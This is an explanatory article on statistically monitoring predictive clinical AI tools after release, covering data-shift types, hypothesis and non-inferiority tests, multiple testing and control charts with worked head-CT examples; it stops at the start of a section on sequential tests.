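# Monitoring clinical AI after release: repeated hypothesis tests and the shortage of labels

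## Why clinical AI is monitored after release, and what a statistical test is

Predictive clinical AI is software that uses patient data to estimate something the clinician does not yet know. This may be a present condition (diagnosis), such as bleeding on a brain scan, or a future event (prognosis), such as death within 30 days. A risk score expresses the estimate as a number, usually a probability, and staff commonly act once it passes a threshold. Monitoring such a tool after release means checking, while hospitals are using it, whether its predictions are still as good as they were in the developer's tests. This requires a *label* for each case, which is the answer the prediction is compared with. A label may come from a clinician's review, a later test or what happened to the patient.

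Systems that generate text, such as the large language models that draft clinical notes, fit this scheme badly. A note has no single correct version, and the same request can produce different notes. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) limit their proposal to predictive tools and list variable output and invented content among the problems it does not yet cover.

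A survey brief from ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health technology policy, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most often to predict the course of inpatients' health or their risks. Citing the same brief, the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that 79% of the hospitals with such tools evaluated or monitored them in some way after putting them into use. Fewer did so for all or most of their models.

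The clinical evidence behind these products is thin. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI-enabled device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by December 5, 2025, 78% of which were in radiology. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three of those trials mainly measured a patient-centered outcome, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patient outcomes. The reviewers found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they may have missed some, and they note that the FDA also has monitoring channels closed to the public. Even so, a hospital's knowledge of how a tool performs in its own patients will depend largely on measurements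 made after installation.

Recalls and incident reports fill little of that gap. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of devices cleared up to July 2023 had been recalled and 5.2% had reported adverse events. Both numbers depend on someone noticing and reporting a fault, and a slow loss of accuracy may never cause a distinct event to report.

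### Measuring accuracy: the head CT example

The following example is invented, and later calculations return to it. A hospital performs 2,000 CT scans of the head a month, and 5% of them, 100 scans, show bleeding. A tool flags the scans on which it detects a bleed. At release its *sensitivity*, the share of true bleeds that it flags, is 90%, so it misses ten bleeds a month. Suppose also that its *specificity*, the share of scans without bleeding that it leaves unflagged, is 95%. A typical month then looks like this:

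| | Bleeding | No bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 95 | 185 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 1,805 | 1,815 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

A radiologist who receives a flag wants to know how likely the patient is to be bleeding. That probability is the *positive predictive value*, here 90 of 185 flagged scans, or 49%. The *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged scans that are free of bleeding, here 1,805 of 1,815, or 99.4%.

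Overall accuracy, the share of all scans that the tool gets right, is 94.75%, but it is a poor guide to the tool's performance. A program that never flagged anything would be right on 95% of scans. If the tool's sensitivity fell to 80%, the number of missed bleeds would double to 20 a month, but accuracy would fall only to 94.25%.

Tools that return a probability have two further properties, calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 will have the event. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the event above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring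 gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model can lose either property and keep the other. For example, if a software fault halved every risk estimate from a well-calibrated model, the estimates would be too low, but the ranking and the AUROC would not change.

### How a working model goes wrong

A predictive model relies on correlations in past patients' data. Developers usually freeze the model before release, but the hospital around it keeps changing. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) call such a frozen model "locked" in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*. Statisticians classify the changes by which part of the data shifts. *X* denotes the model's inputs, and *Y* denotes the outcome it predicts.

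In *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs *X* changes, but the probability of the outcome *Y* at any given *X* stays the same. Examples from Dolin and colleagues include an aging patient population and a new laboratory assay for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) whose results are not comparable with those of the old assay. The aging population is a purer case, because a new assay can also change the relation between the recorded input and the outcome. If the new assay reads a fifth higher on the same blood, a given recorded value now accompanies a lower risk of heart attack than it did before.

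In *label shift*, the frequency of the outcome changes, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Flu is the standard example because more patients have it in winter, but a patient with flu in January resembles one with flu in July. A pure label shift changes a model's predictive values but not its sensitivity or specificity. In the head CT example, if the share of scans with bleeding halved to 2.5%, the unchanged tool's positive predictive value would drop from 49% to 32%, so about two in three flags would be false. A hospital that knows the old and new frequencies can often correct for the shift without retraining the model, by adjusting its probabilities or moving its threshold.

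*Concept drift* is a change in the probability of the outcome given the same inputs. Feng and colleagues imagine a model that warns of dangerous drops in blood pressure, in a hospital that adopts a new treatment guideline for low blood pressure. Medication history, one of the model's inputs, then no longer predicts future blood pressure as it did before. Rescaling for frequency won't correct this, because the relationship the model learned is out of date.

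These changes do not necessarily make a model less accurate. A model may be just as accurate when its patients are older, so evidence of a shift is not by itself evidence of lost accuracy.

Accuracy does fall in practice, however. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after release, while nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds. System A estimated the risk that a ward patient would need intensive care within 24 hours. Its AUROC was 0.82 in validation, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 afterwards. Its calibration worsened earlier and by more. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as real ones and below 1 when predictions are too extreme, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71 over the same periods. A hospital monitoring only the AUROC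 would therefore have seen almost no change in the first six months, even though the risk estimates that determined which patients crossed the escalation threshold were already miscalibrated.

System D, which used features from CT and MR images to predict an adverse outcome within 30 days, showed the opposite pattern. Its ranking worsened more than its calibration. The AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.79, well outside the margins of error of the two estimates, while the slope fell only to 0.89. A third system, for diagnostic support in outpatient clinics, barely lost any discrimination. Across the four systems, Kopanitsa found that worsening calibration was associated with missing and late input data far more consistently than with changes in patient demographics. These are associations from a single organization, and outsiders can't compare the numbers with a vendor's own because Kopanitsa anonymized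 the systems. Still, the results show that an unchanged model can't be assumed to keep performing as it did in validation.

A clinical AI tool can get worse over time, or it can perform badly from the start in a new place. The Epic Sepsis Model, which Abulibdeh and colleagues describe as deployed in more than half of US hospitals, missed 67% of patients with sepsis in one outside evaluation while alerting on 18% of all hospitalized patients. These figures show poor performance but not decline, because they include no earlier, better measurement from the same hospital, though critics often cite the model as a case of drift. Monitoring should catch both kinds of failure, but they require different comparisons.

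### From occasional checks to statistical tests

Dolin and colleagues at Arizona State University describe the usual practice as manual, sporadic and reactive, with clinicians calculating average performance from time to time and looking more closely when something seems wrong. By then, patients may have been harmed. An average can also hide a decline in one group of patients, much as overall accuracy hid the doubling of missed bleeds in the head CT example.

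It is hard to establish how many products come with anything better. Dolin and colleagues report, from a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a post-deployment surveillance plan. That review studied gaps in reporting, so the 9% is a safer guide to what documents contain than to what companies do. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, read 519 public FDA summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 and found evidence of "traceability" in 43 of them, or 8.3%. That category includes audit procedures, logging and records of where data came from as well as continuous evaluation, so the share that describes monitoring itself can only be the same or smaller. They had also set aside 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence, and including those lowers the share to about 4%. As Salih and colleagues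 acknowledge, a manufacturer may do the work and leave it out of the public summary. These low shares are therefore compatible with the 79% of hospitals that report some monitoring, since they describe manufacturers' public documents and the 79% comes from hospitals' own accounts. Neither kind of figure measures how good the monitoring is.

Dolin and colleagues propose replacing occasional checks with a series of formal hypothesis tests that compare data from before and after release. They call a method "statistically valid" if it has explicit guarantees on its error rates under assumptions stated in advance, and if others can reproduce it. Feng and colleagues had already recommended in 2022 that hospitals adapt control charts to monitor AI and set up dedicated units to run them. Factories developed these charts to watch production lines, and hospitals later adopted them for quality control.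 The 2025 paper by Dolin and colleagues mainly adds a common form, in which each question about a deployed model becomes a test with its own hypotheses and stated risk of error.

### What a hypothesis test does

Suppose reviewers at the invented hospital have established whether each head scan from one month shows a bleed, and they count 100 bleeds. The tool flagged 84 of them, whereas at release it caught 90% of bleeds. Has it got worse?

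A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% will not catch exactly 90 of every 100 bleeds, because some months bring more bleeds that are faint or otherwise hard to detect. Feng and colleagues use the quality-control terms *common-cause variation* for the ordinary scatter of a stable system and *special-cause variation* for variation that signals an unexpected change. A hypothesis test is a rule, with known odds of being wrong, for telling the two apart.

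The rule starts with two hypotheses. The *null hypothesis*, which the hospital keeps unless the data give strong enough evidence against it, is that sensitivity is still 90%. The *alternative hypothesis* is that sensitivity has fallen. Before looking at the data, the hospital decides to raise an alarm if the tool misses 16 or more of the 100 bleeds. If the null hypothesis is true, and each bleed independently has a 10% chance of being missed, the binomial distribution gives a 4% probability of 16 or more misses. So in a month when nothing is wrong, the hospital has a 4% chance of a *false alarm*, which statisticians call a type I error. The tool in the example missed 16, so the hospital rejects the null hypothesis and investigates, knowing that the alarm could be false.

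A test can also produce a *missed alarm*, or type II error, in which sensitivity has fallen but the test gives no signal. This is less likely when the fall is larger. If true sensitivity has fallen to 80%, the tool will miss 16 or more bleeds, enough to trigger a signal, in 87% of months. That 87% is the test's *power*, the probability that it detects a fall of a given size, and the remaining 13% is the probability of a missed alarm. If sensitivity has fallen only to 85%, the power is 43%.

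With a fixed number of cases, changing the limit reduces one error only by increasing the other. If the hospital lowers its limit to 15 misses, its power to detect the drop to 85% rises from 43% to 54%, but the risk of a false alarm also rises, from 4% to 7%. More cases would let the hospital reduce both errors, but each case needs a label.

A month without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the tool is still working well. Under the original limit, a tool whose sensitivity had fallen to 85%, and that missed five more bleeds a month than at release, would pass the test more often than not. Even this modest test requires a lot of work from reviewers, because the missed bleeds are among the scans that the tool did not flag. To count them, somebody must check more than 1,800 unflagged scans for bleeds.

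## The hypotheses that monitoring tests

The hospital in the head CT example tested one null hypothesis, that sensitivity was still 90%. It may also want to know whether its patients have changed, or whether the tool still meets a minimum standard, and each question needs its own null hypothesis. Dolin and colleagues define six pairs of hypotheses, three about the data and three about the model's performance. Their paper proposes an order for running the tests but contains no experiments.

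In the table below, *s* stands for the model's inputs, *c* for clinical and demographic facts about the patient that are not among those inputs, and *y* for the label. The variable *z* is 1 when a prediction is correct and 0 when it is wrong. A distribution *p* describes how often each combination of values occurs, and *M* is a performance measure such as sensitivity. The subscript 0 marks the period before release and 1 the period after it. Somebody has to choose the limits τ (tau) in advance.

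| Test | Null hypothesis | Alternative | Data needed after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | p₀(s, c) = p₁(s, c) | p₀(s, c) ≠ p₁(s, c) | Inputs and patient facts, no labels |
| Outcome frequency | p₀(y) = p₁(y) | p₀(y) ≠ p₁(y) | Labels |
| Joint distribution | p₀(s, c, y) = p₁(s, c, y) | p₀(s, c, y) ≠ p₁(s, c, y) | Inputs, patient facts and labels |
| Tolerated drop | M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ | M₀ − M₁ > τ | Predictions and labels |
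| Fixed minimum | M₁ ≥ τ | M₁ < τ | Predictions and labels |
| Location of errors | p₀(s, c, z) = p₁(s, c, z) | p₀(s, c, z) ≠ p₁(s, c, z) | Inputs, patient facts, predictions and labels |

### Tests for a change in the data

The null hypothesis of the input test is that the mix of patients and recordings is the same as before release. A hospital can run this test on data it already collects. A rejection means something has changed, perhaps a scanner or the wards that send patients, and the hospital should look for the cause and then check performance. A rejection can also trigger a remedy directly. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports a study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals in which drift alarms triggered updates of the model, and its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic improved.

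Interpreting a rejection as covariate shift also requires assuming that the relation between inputs and outcome hasn't changed. Dolin and colleagues concede that users can't normally verify this without a separate test.

The frequency test compares how common the outcome is in the two periods. It needs labels, but fewer than the joint test, because it estimates one proportion rather than a whole distribution. If the change is a pure label shift, the hospital can correct the model's probabilities by multiplying each one by p₁(y)/p₀(y) and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose bleeds fall from 5% to 2.5% of head scans and a tool gives one scan a 50% probability of bleeding. The hospital multiplies the probability of bleeding by 2.5/5 and the probability of no bleeding by 97.5/95, which gives 0.25 and 0.513. After rescaling, the corrected risk of bleeding is 33%.

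The joint test has the most demanding null hypothesis of the three, that every combination of inputs, patient facts and outcome is as common as it was. If that is true, a frozen model must perform exactly as before. To look for concept drift with this test, Dolin and colleagues assume that the inputs haven't changed, because otherwise an aging patient population alone could cause a rejection. They suggest testing the outcome frequency first and using the joint test only if that frequency is stable.

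That order can mislead the hospital, because a change in the relation between inputs and outcome usually also changes how often the outcome occurs. The hospital may then mistake concept drift for label shift and apply the wrong correction. A safer procedure, which the paper also mentions, is to compare the inputs separately among patients with the outcome and among patients without it. Concept drift changes the inputs within these groups, but label shift does not. The hospital needs enough labeled cases in each group to make this comparison, and if it finds concept drift, it will need more labels to recalibrate or retrain the model.

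### Tests of performance

The tolerated-drop test compares performance after release with a baseline. A rejection means the model has lost more than the tolerated amount, and the hospital should then restrict, recalibrate or withdraw it while looking for the cause. The fixed-minimum test does not use the baseline, so with a minimum of 80%, a tool whose sensitivity fell from 95% to 81% would still comply. But it can detect a tool that performed badly at a hospital from the first day, which a comparison with that hospital's own earlier results would miss.

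Both tests use averages, so neither would detect a change if the head CT tool began to miss fewer bleeds in young patients and more in old ones. The location-of-errors test is meant to detect this, because its null hypothesis covers which patients the model gets right as well as how many. After a rejection, the hospital searches for the affected patients, which requires many labels in each candidate group. Because the null hypothesis also covers *s* and *c*, a change in the mix of patients will lead to rejection even if the model is as accurate as before for every kind of patient, a drawback that Dolin and colleagues do not discuss. A hospital therefore has to compare accuracy among similar patients before it concludes that anything is wrong with the model.

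Only the input test runs without labels, which helps explain why later work, such as *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference (2026)*, describes the paper as identifying label scarcity as the central open challenge.

### Test statistics, from proportions to images

For each of these tests, the hospital condenses its data into one number, the *test statistic*, and compares it with a limit. For sensitivity, this number can be the count of missed bleeds. Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 80% and checks this on the same 100 bleeds as before. The null hypothesis is that sensitivity is 80% or higher, and the hospital calculates the limit at exactly 80%, where a false alarm is most likely. At 80% sensitivity, the binomial distribution gives a 5.6% probability of 27 or more misses and a 3.4% probability of 28 or more. To keep the probability of a false alarm below 5%, the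 hospital raises an alarm at 28 or more misses. The tool missed 16, so there is no alarm.

For a tolerated drop, the hospital must also allow for uncertainty in the baseline. Say the developer's figure of 90% came from 450 flagged bleeds out of 500, and the tolerated drop is five percentage points. With *m* for the observed sensitivities and *n* for the numbers of bleeds, the usual statistic is

z = (m₀ − m₁ − τ) / √( m₀(1 − m₀)/n₀ + m₁(1 − m₁)/n₁ )

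Here z is a standard score, not the correctness indicator. The numerator is the observed drop beyond the tolerated one, 0.90 − 0.84 − 0.05 = 0.01. The denominator, 0.039, is the typical size of chance variation in that difference. The result is 0.26, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, which rejects only above 1.64, does not raise an alarm. The same 84 flagged bleeds did trigger an alarm earlier, when the null hypothesis was that sensitivity had not fallen at all. With a five-point tolerance, the hospital would raise an alarm only if the tool flagged 77 bleeds or fewer.

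Tests of the data need statistics that compare whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for one numerical variable, such as age. For every age *x*, the hospital calculates F₀(x), the share of earlier patients who were that age or younger, and F₁(x), the same share among recent patients. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test rejects when D exceeds 1.36 × √((n₀ + n₁)/(n₀n₁)). With 2,000 scans in each period, this limit is 0.043. If 60% of the earlier patients were 70 or younger and 54% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.06 and the hospital gets an alarm. With 200 scans in each period, the limit would be 0.136, and a D of 0.06 would not trigger an alarm. The KS test compares one variable at a time, so it can miss a change in the relationship between two variables.

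*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares many variables at once, including the long lists of numbers into which a neural network condenses an image. It starts from a *kernel*, a formula for the similarity of two cases. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant σ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. Averaging over all pairs of cases gives

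MMD² = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

If both periods have the same distribution, new cases resemble old ones about as much as they resemble each other, and the MMD is close to zero. If a new scanner produces images unlike the old ones, similarity between the periods drops and the MMD rises.

It is still hard to say how large an MMD is too large. Dolin and colleagues quote a general formula that gives a limit of about 0.11 for 2,000 cases in each period and a kernel like this one. Two samples of that size from the same distribution typically have an MMD of 0.03 or less, so this limit is very cautious and the test can miss real changes.

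A *permutation test* derives the limit from the data. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used one on chest X-rays. They calculated an approximate MMD between 200 reference images and 200 later ones. They then pooled the 400 images and, 999 times, shuffled them into two random groups of 200 and recalculated the MMD. If *b* of the shuffled values were at least as large as the original one, the p-value was (1 + b)/(1 + 999). With b = 12, for example, the p-value is 0.013, and a test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis.

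This works because, under the null hypothesis, "before" and "after" are arbitrary tags. The real value is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it falls in the top 5% only 5% of the time. This reasoning holds for any measure of distance, which is why Dolin and colleagues recommend the procedure. Their formula leaves out the two 1s, so it can return a p-value of zero and allows slightly more false alarms than the stated rate. Shuffling also assumes that cases are interchangeable. Repeat scans of one patient are not independent cases, so a hospital with many of them should shuffle patients instead of scans.

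### Running the tests in a chain

Dolin and colleagues arrange the tests in a sequence. The hospital first tests for a change in the data. If it finds one, it tests performance, and if performance has dropped, it searches for the affected patients, collects labels for them and recalibrates the model. This saves resources because the hospital tests performance only when it has some reason to suspect a problem. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) likewise propose using alarms about changes in the data to trigger expensive labeling.

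Many such alarms will reveal no problem with the model and will waste some labeling. In the 239,235 chest X-rays that Kore and colleagues collected from a hospital system in Ontario, an MMD test detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, while the model's average AUROC hardly changed. Badea and colleagues altered the internal image representations of two classifiers in six ways that, by construction, left every output the same. An MMD test on the representations raised an alarm all six times, and a test on the outputs never did. These alterations were artificial, but they prove that a valid alarm about the data can be irrelevant to the model's predictions.

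A more serious problem is that performance can drop with no visible change in the inputs. Dolin and colleagues define concept drift as requiring that the inputs stay the same, so the input test cannot detect it. A test at the 5% level would raise an alarm 5% of the time, just as it would if nothing had changed. The hospital that changes its treatment of low blood pressure may see the same kinds of patients, with the same charts, while its warning model becomes less accurate.

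The joint test, which belongs to the data stage of the chain, could detect this drift. But it needs labels, and a hospital that has labels can measure performance directly. The chain therefore saves labels only when the later tests run in response to a positive input test, and that arrangement does not cover concept drift.

Even for changes that do affect the inputs, each test in the chain reduces the power to detect them. If the input test has a 60% chance of detecting a harmful change and the performance test an 80% chance, and the two are independent, the chain detects it 48% of the time.

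Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue for testing performance from the start. They think an alarm should separate harmful shifts from benign ones, rather than covariate shift from label shift. They add that real changes rarely fit the textbook categories. In an epidemic, a disease may become more common while its symptoms also change. Their null hypothesis is that the model's average error has risen by no more than a tolerated amount, which is the tolerated-drop test in other notation, and they design the test for repeated use as labels arrive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same null hypothesis. The objection to this approach is that it needs many labels. A reasonable compromise is to test performance on a modest labeled sample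 at fixed intervals, whether or not the inputs have changed, and to run additional checks after a data alarm.

### What the absence of an alarm proves

Under all six null hypotheses, nothing is wrong. The stated false-alarm rate therefore limits how often a hospital will wrongly suspect a tool, but not how often it will miss a real problem.

Dolin and colleagues write that the tolerated-drop test is "particularly useful for demonstrating sustained performance", and their decision rule accepts the null hypothesis whenever the statistic stays below its limit. The hypotheses do not support this interpretation. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that performance has dropped by more than τ, but failing to reject it can simply mean that there were too few labels. A hospital that labeled three bleeds a year would almost never get an alarm, so the rule would treat its performance as sustained almost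 every year, even if it had dropped by more than τ.

Drug researchers met the same problem when they wanted to show that a new treatment was not meaningfully worse than an old one. Their solution, the *non-inferiority* test, reverses the hypotheses. For a deployed model, the null hypothesis becomes M₀ − M₁ > τ, meaning the model has degraded by more than the margin τ, and the hospital has to reject it to show that the model is still good enough. *Beyond Point Estimates (2026)* gives the rule for comparing two prediction models. The user calculates a confidence interval for the candidate's performance minus the reference's, and rejects the null hypothesis only if the lower end of that interval is above −τ.

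*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) builds a monitoring method on this design. The method outputs either "suitable" or "inconclusive", so a sample that is too small yields "inconclusive". It needs no labels from the new site, but its error guarantee depends on how well it can estimate the model's accuracy there. A hospital that has labels can use the same hypotheses equally well.

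The same reversal works for a fixed minimum. In the next table, the alarm test's null hypothesis is that sensitivity is at least 80%, and the reversed test's null hypothesis is that it is below 80%. Each test rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

| Labeled bleeds | Alarm test: misses that trigger an alarm | Chance of no alarm if true sensitivity is 70% | Reversed test: misses allowed for a pass | Chance of a pass if true sensitivity is 90% |
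|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 or more | 30% | 13 or fewer | 88% |
| 20 | 8 or more | 77% | 0 | 12% |

With 20 labeled bleeds, the alarm test misses about three in four tools that are ten points below the minimum. The reversed test rarely passes such a tool, but it usually fails to pass a good one too. With fewer than 14 labeled bleeds, a tool can't pass the reversed test even with a perfect record. A shortage of labels does harm under either test, but the reversed test lets the hospital see that it doesn't yet know whether the tool meets the minimum, while the alarm test makes the shortage look like good news.

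The tool in the example, with 16 misses out of 100, neither triggers an alarm nor passes. A 90% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 77% to 89%, which includes the required 80%. Reporting that interval would be more useful to the hospital than either test alone. If the interval is entirely below 80%, the hospital needs to act. An interval entirely above 80% shows that the tool meets the requirement, and if the interval contains 80%, the hospital needs more labels.

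Developers already face the reversed burden of proof before release. In November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared Scaida BrainCT-ICH, a tool that flags suspected bleeds on head CT. According to the published summary, the manufacturer had to show that the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals for both sensitivity and specificity exceeded 80%. The study used 294 scans, 188 of which showed bleeding. Sensitivity was 86.7% (95% interval 81.1% to 90.8%), so the tool met the sensitivity requirement by about one percentage point. With half as many bleeds and the same sensitivity, the lower end would have been about 78% and the tool would have failed. A hospital that later monitored the tool with an alarm test would apply a weaker standard than the tool met for clearance.

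The alarm test is still defensible. If a hospital secures enough labels in advance to give the test high power to detect a stated drop, the absence of an alarm is evidence against a drop of that size. Dolin and colleagues ask for control of both kinds of error. The alarm test also avoids casting doubt on good tools month after month. With the five-point tolerance and the baseline of 450 out of 500, suppose the tool caught 90 of this month's 100 bleeds, exactly its rate at release. A non-inferiority test at the 5% level would still not establish that the loss was below five points. Switching off a tool after every inconclusive month would make little sense. The alarm test is workable for routine surveillance, but anyone who wants to state that a tool still performs as it did at release needs the non-inferiority version.

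### Who sets the tolerated margin

Both designs depend on τ. Dolin and colleagues say it should reflect a clinically meaningful drop for the given application, but they give no procedure for finding it.

One way to start setting a margin is to convert percentages into numbers of patients. In the head CT example, a five-point drop in sensitivity means five more missed bleeds a month, while a five-point drop in specificity means 95 more false flags, which doubles their number. A single margin for both measures would treat these drops as equivalent, which few radiologists would do. The margin should also depend on what happens after an error. Radiologists still read the scans that Scaida BrainCT-ICH does not flag, so a miss mainly means that the patient's scan is read later. If nobody read the unflagged scans, the same drop in sensitivity would be far more dangerous, and the margin should be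 much narrower.

In drug trials, the margin is based on the older drug's benefit over placebo, and a sensible margin preserves most of that benefit. The equivalent for clinical AI would be the tool's benefit over care without it. Hardly any tools have a measured benefit of this kind because, as Abulibdeh and colleagues found, so few trials of these devices measure patient outcomes. The margin for most products is therefore a matter of judgment, so it matters who sets it.

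In practice, the manufacturer often sets the margin. *AEGIS*, a paper on the governance of adaptive medical AI, describes the FDA's predetermined change control plans, in which manufacturers specify in advance the acceptable modifications to a model and the criteria for making them. A manufacturer knows its model best, but it also benefits from a wide margin because it means fewer alarms. The hospital's clinicians know how a missed bleed harms their patients and how many false flags they can handle. They should at least approve the margin before anyone sees the monitoring data, because someone who has seen the data can choose a margin to fit any result.

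Without a margin, the size of the test set can determine whether a difference counts as significant. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes how China's medical products regulator classifies updates that come from new training data. An update counts as major, and needs a new submission, if performance has changed significantly since the last registration. Under this rule, a trivial difference counts as major if the test set is very large, and a serious one can pass as minor if the test set is small. A manufacturer who wants to avoid a new submission therefore has a reason to test on fewer cases.

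The margin also needs a fixed starting point. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, describes "bio-creep", in which each new drug is slightly worse than the last but still within the margin, and the small losses add up. The same can happen when a hospital compares a tool's performance each quarter with the quarter before. With a five-point margin, sensitivity could fall by four points every quarter, from 90% to 74% over a year, and each drop would be within the limit. If the hospital instead compared each quarter with the release figure of 90%, the tool would be outside the margin by the second quarter, when sensitivity reached 82%.

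## Testing again and again without too many false alarms

The head CT test has a 4% chance of a false alarm in a month when nothing is wrong, but the hospital will run it every month. If each month's test uses new cases and nothing goes wrong all year, the chance of no false alarms is 0.96^12, or 61%, so the chance of at least one is 39%. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, it is 46%.

Monitoring more tools and patient groups also produces more false alarms. If the hospital tests the sensitivity of five tools in four patient groups each month, it runs 20 tests a month, or 240 a year. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it can expect 12 false alarms a year even if every tool is working as it should. Staff who keep investigating false alarms are likely to start ignoring alarms.

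The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted risk of a false alarm among the tests. To keep the risk for a whole year at 5%, the hospital allows a risk of 0.42% for each monthly test. In the head CT example, the limit then rises from 16 missed bleeds to 20, and the chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity to 80% drops from 87% to 54%.

A hospital could instead pool all its cases since release and recalculate the result whenever a label arrives. The risk of a false alarm then grows more slowly, because successive results share most of their data, but anyone who keeps checking an ordinary 5% test as data accumulate will eventually get one. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with 1,000 sequences of up to 1,000 observations and an ordinary confidence bound with a 10% error rate. When they checked the bound continuously, the share of sequences with at least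 one error soon passed 10%.

### Control charts

A control chart plots a statistic over time and marks the limits of its normal range. The oldest type, the *Shewhart chart*, usually sets these limits three standard deviations from the baseline average. In the head CT example, the tool misses ten bleeds a month on average, with a standard deviation of three, so the upper limit is 19 and the hospital gets an alarm in any month with 20 or more misses.

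Two averages describe such a chart. The *average run length* is the average time to a false alarm when nothing changes. A working tool misses 20 or more bleeds in 0.2% of months, so the average run length is about 500 months, or 42 years. The *detection delay* is the average time from a real change to the alarm. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the chance of an alarm each month is 54% and the average delay is 1.9 months. If sensitivity falls only to 85%, the average delay is more than nine months, because the chart uses each month's result separately and doesn't combine the evidence from several slightly bad months in a row.

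The *EWMA* (exponentially weighted moving average) chart remembers earlier months. With *x* for the latest count and *E* for the running average, the update is

Eₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁

A λ of 0.2 gives the latest month a weight of 20%. The weighted average varies a third as much as a single month's count, so three standard deviations above the baseline is 13 misses instead of 19. If the tool started missing 15 bleeds every month, the average would pass 13 in the fifth month.

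The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart adds up evidence for a change and never lets the total fall below zero. When the hospital can specify the change it wants to detect, each case contributes the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is after the change and before it. For a rise in missed bleeds from 10% to 20%, the contributions are

- for a miss, ln(0.20/0.10) = ln 2 = 0.693
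- for a detection, ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118

One miss raises the total from zero to 0.693. Four detections then lower it to 0.222, and another miss raises it to 0.915. At 90% sensitivity, each bleed changes the total by an average of 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.118 = −0.037, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 80% sensitivity, the average change is +0.044, and the total climbs until it crosses the limit.

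The next table compares this CUSUM with the two monthly rules. It assumes 100 labeled bleeds a month, independent cases and a change on the first day of a month. The CUSUM figures are approximate.

| Alarm rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay if sensitivity falls to 80% | Average delay if it falls to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more misses in a month | 2 years | 1.1 months | 2.3 months |
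| CUSUM above 4.3 | 2 years | 0.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 20 or more misses in a month | 42 years | 1.9 months | 9.4 months |
| CUSUM above 7.2 | 42 years | 1.5 months | 5.4 months |

The CUSUM detects the fall faster in every comparison, but the difference is large only when the fall is small and the hospital tolerates very few false alarms.

Delays can be much shorter when each patient provides more information. Feng and colleagues simulated a model that forecasts blood pressure, with one new patient at each time point, and changed the relation between inputs and outcome at point 30. Their CUSUM raised an alarm at point 35. This was one simulated run with a fairly large change, but the type of outcome also helped shorten the delay. Every patient's blood pressure shows how far off the forecast was, whereas only the 5% of head scans with a bleed can be used to estimate sensitivity.

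When the rates before and after a change are known, the average run length of a CUSUM chart can be calculated. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) cites the classical result that, in this case, no other procedure with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average detection delay. Dolin and colleagues are therefore too harsh on the CUSUM when they classify control charts as heuristics, in contrast to tests with guaranteed error rates.

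The CUSUM assumes that the model's original sensitivity is known, but the developer only estimated it. The model flagged 450 of 500 bleeds, which gives an estimate of 90% but is also compatible with a true sensitivity of 88%. If the true sensitivity had been 88% all along, the CUSUM with a limit of 4.3 would raise a false alarm about every seven months instead of every two years. Labels can also be misleading when clinicians treat patients because of a prediction, and some researchers have adapted the CUSUM to that case.

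### Tests that stay valid at every look

A control chart will raise a false alarm sooner or later, but a *sequential test* keeps the chance of ever raising one below a stated limit, however often the hospital checks the data.

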